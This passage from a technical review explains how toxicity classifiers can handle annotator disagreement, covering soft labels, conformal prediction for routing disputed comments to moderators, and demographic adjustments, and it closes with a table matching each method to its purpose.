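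With a simple classifier on top of BERT, macro-F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.72 on news comments, from 0.77 to 0.78 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.58 to 0.64 on a third dataset. The last gain is the least certain because that dataset had only 313 training texts. Pavlopoulos and Likas also tuned the polarisation cut-off for the new method on held-out texts but made no such adjustment to the ordinary classifier.

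Because the final verdict doesn't use the third class, much of the benefit may come simply from keeping polarised texts out of the other two. Pavlopoulos and Likas mention a two-class alternative based on the same score that may do equally well with much less training. The third output can also be used to predict whether a text will polarise people, which it did with an F1 between 0.46 and 0.58.

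### Predicting disagreement and sending texts to moderators

Villate-Castillo and colleagues train a DistilBERT classifier to predict a comment's disagreement score d directly, along with its toxicity score. The training loss combines the errors of the two predictions. The toxicity error is a form of cross-entropy that gives less weight to comments the model already classifies easily. The disagreement error, in one version, is the squared difference between the predicted and actual d.

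They then use conformal prediction to decide which outputs are too uncertain to act on. This technique turns a score into a set of plausible labels, using labelled comments that the model didn't see in training. With 99 such comments and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. For each comment, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct label from 1. A large result means the model was badly wrong.
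2. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. For a new comment, keep every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

A comment with a toxicity score of 0.8 keeps only the label "toxic", because the 0.2 probability of "not toxic" is too low. A comment with a score of 0.55 keeps both labels, so it goes to a moderator. If new comments resemble the 99 used for calibration, the set of labels kept will include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average.

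The correct label in this guarantee is the majority vote. A set with both labels always contains it, so a poor classifier can meet the target by sending more comments to moderators. The 90% is also an average over all comments and may not hold for the disputed ones.

The same technique puts a range around the predicted disagreement. A comment also goes to a moderator if the top of its range exceeds a limit the moderators choose.

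Learning to predict disagreement raised the F1 of the toxicity verdicts from 71.6 to at most 72.5. Whether or not it also predicted disagreement, the system had misclassified about 41% of the comments it sent for review because of an uncertain toxicity score. That is a good result, because even comments with a score of exactly 0.5 should be misclassified only half the time.

The second output was more useful for finding disputed comments. Its flags had a correlation of 0.46 with annotator disagreement, compared with 0.28 for flags based on an ordinary classifier's toxicity score. But the predicted ranges were wide, spanning about 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the limit set to catch 85% of disputed comments, the system also flagged 56% of the others. A busy website would have to accept more missed disputes or hire many moderators. The tests used only comments with at least ten votes, which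 are toxic more often than usual, so the workload on ordinary traffic could be quite different.

### When annotator demographics help

If groups of people judge toxicity differently, giving a model a person's demographic details along with the text might help it predict that person's label. Earlier studies had conflicting results. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, find that whether it helps depends on the data.

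Researchers took a hate speech dataset that included demographic details about its annotators and randomly split it into training and test sets 1,400 times. For each split, they trained one model with the demographic details and one without. They used ROC AUC to measure how well each model predicted individual annotators' labels.

Demographics helped most when annotators largely agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. With three classes, the gain correlated at −0.32 with disagreement in the training data and at +0.26 with disagreement in the test data. Cai and Zafarani suggest that clear training data makes group patterns easier to learn, and that disputed test comments have more disagreement for those patterns to explain. The rule must have a limit, because if annotators agreed on everything, there would be no group differences to learn.

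Removing the "unclear" class almost eliminated the correlation with test disagreement (0.01) but strengthened the correlation with training disagreement to −0.89. Much of the disagreement had been about whether a comment was unclear. Gains also tended to be larger with more training data, and when the training and test data had the same combinations of traits.

They then built a model that uses demographics only when the text leaves it unsure:

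final output = text-only output + α × demographic adjustment

The value of α rises from near 0 to near 1 as the text-only prediction becomes less certain. Cai and Zafarani first train the text-only part on individual labels and soft labels together. They then freeze that part and train the adjustment with cross-entropy on individual labels, giving more weight to uncertain cases.

With BERTweet, a BERT-style model for tweets, this raised ROC AUC from 87.1 to 87.4 on the hate speech dataset and from 71.6 to 75.7 on a smaller dataset of offensive comments. Simply adding the details to the input gave 87.2 and 73.9. Putting them in a prompt for a language model that had not been trained for the task lowered ROC AUC in five of six tests. These modest gains are consistent with the survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which group membership explained little of the variation between individuals.

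### Matching the method to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no verdict close to majority opinion | Majority or soft labels | A few votes per text |
| Scores that estimate the toxic share | Soft labels | Individual votes, preferably many per text |
| Correcting for unreliable annotators | Learned soft labels | Votes and a set of trusted labels |
| Sending disputed texts to moderators | Disagreement prediction with conformal review | Votes, and labelled texts from current traffic |
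| Predicting how a particular person or group would judge a text | Annotator heads or a demographic adjustment | Many labels per annotator, or their demographic details |

Someone who uses annotator heads or demographics also has to decide whose opinion the classifier should predict. Averaging everyone's opinions again loses much of the disagreement these methods are meant to keep.

Better calibration matters most when an operator wants a threshold other than 0.5. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag comments with a toxic share above 0.25. With soft labels and enough data, a threshold of 0.25 does this. A classifier trained on majority votes of three annotators would give a comment with a toxic share of 0.25 a score of 0.16, so a threshold of 0.25 would flag only comments with a toxic share above about 0.33. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.16,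 but would first have to work out how far the majority labels had shifted the scores.
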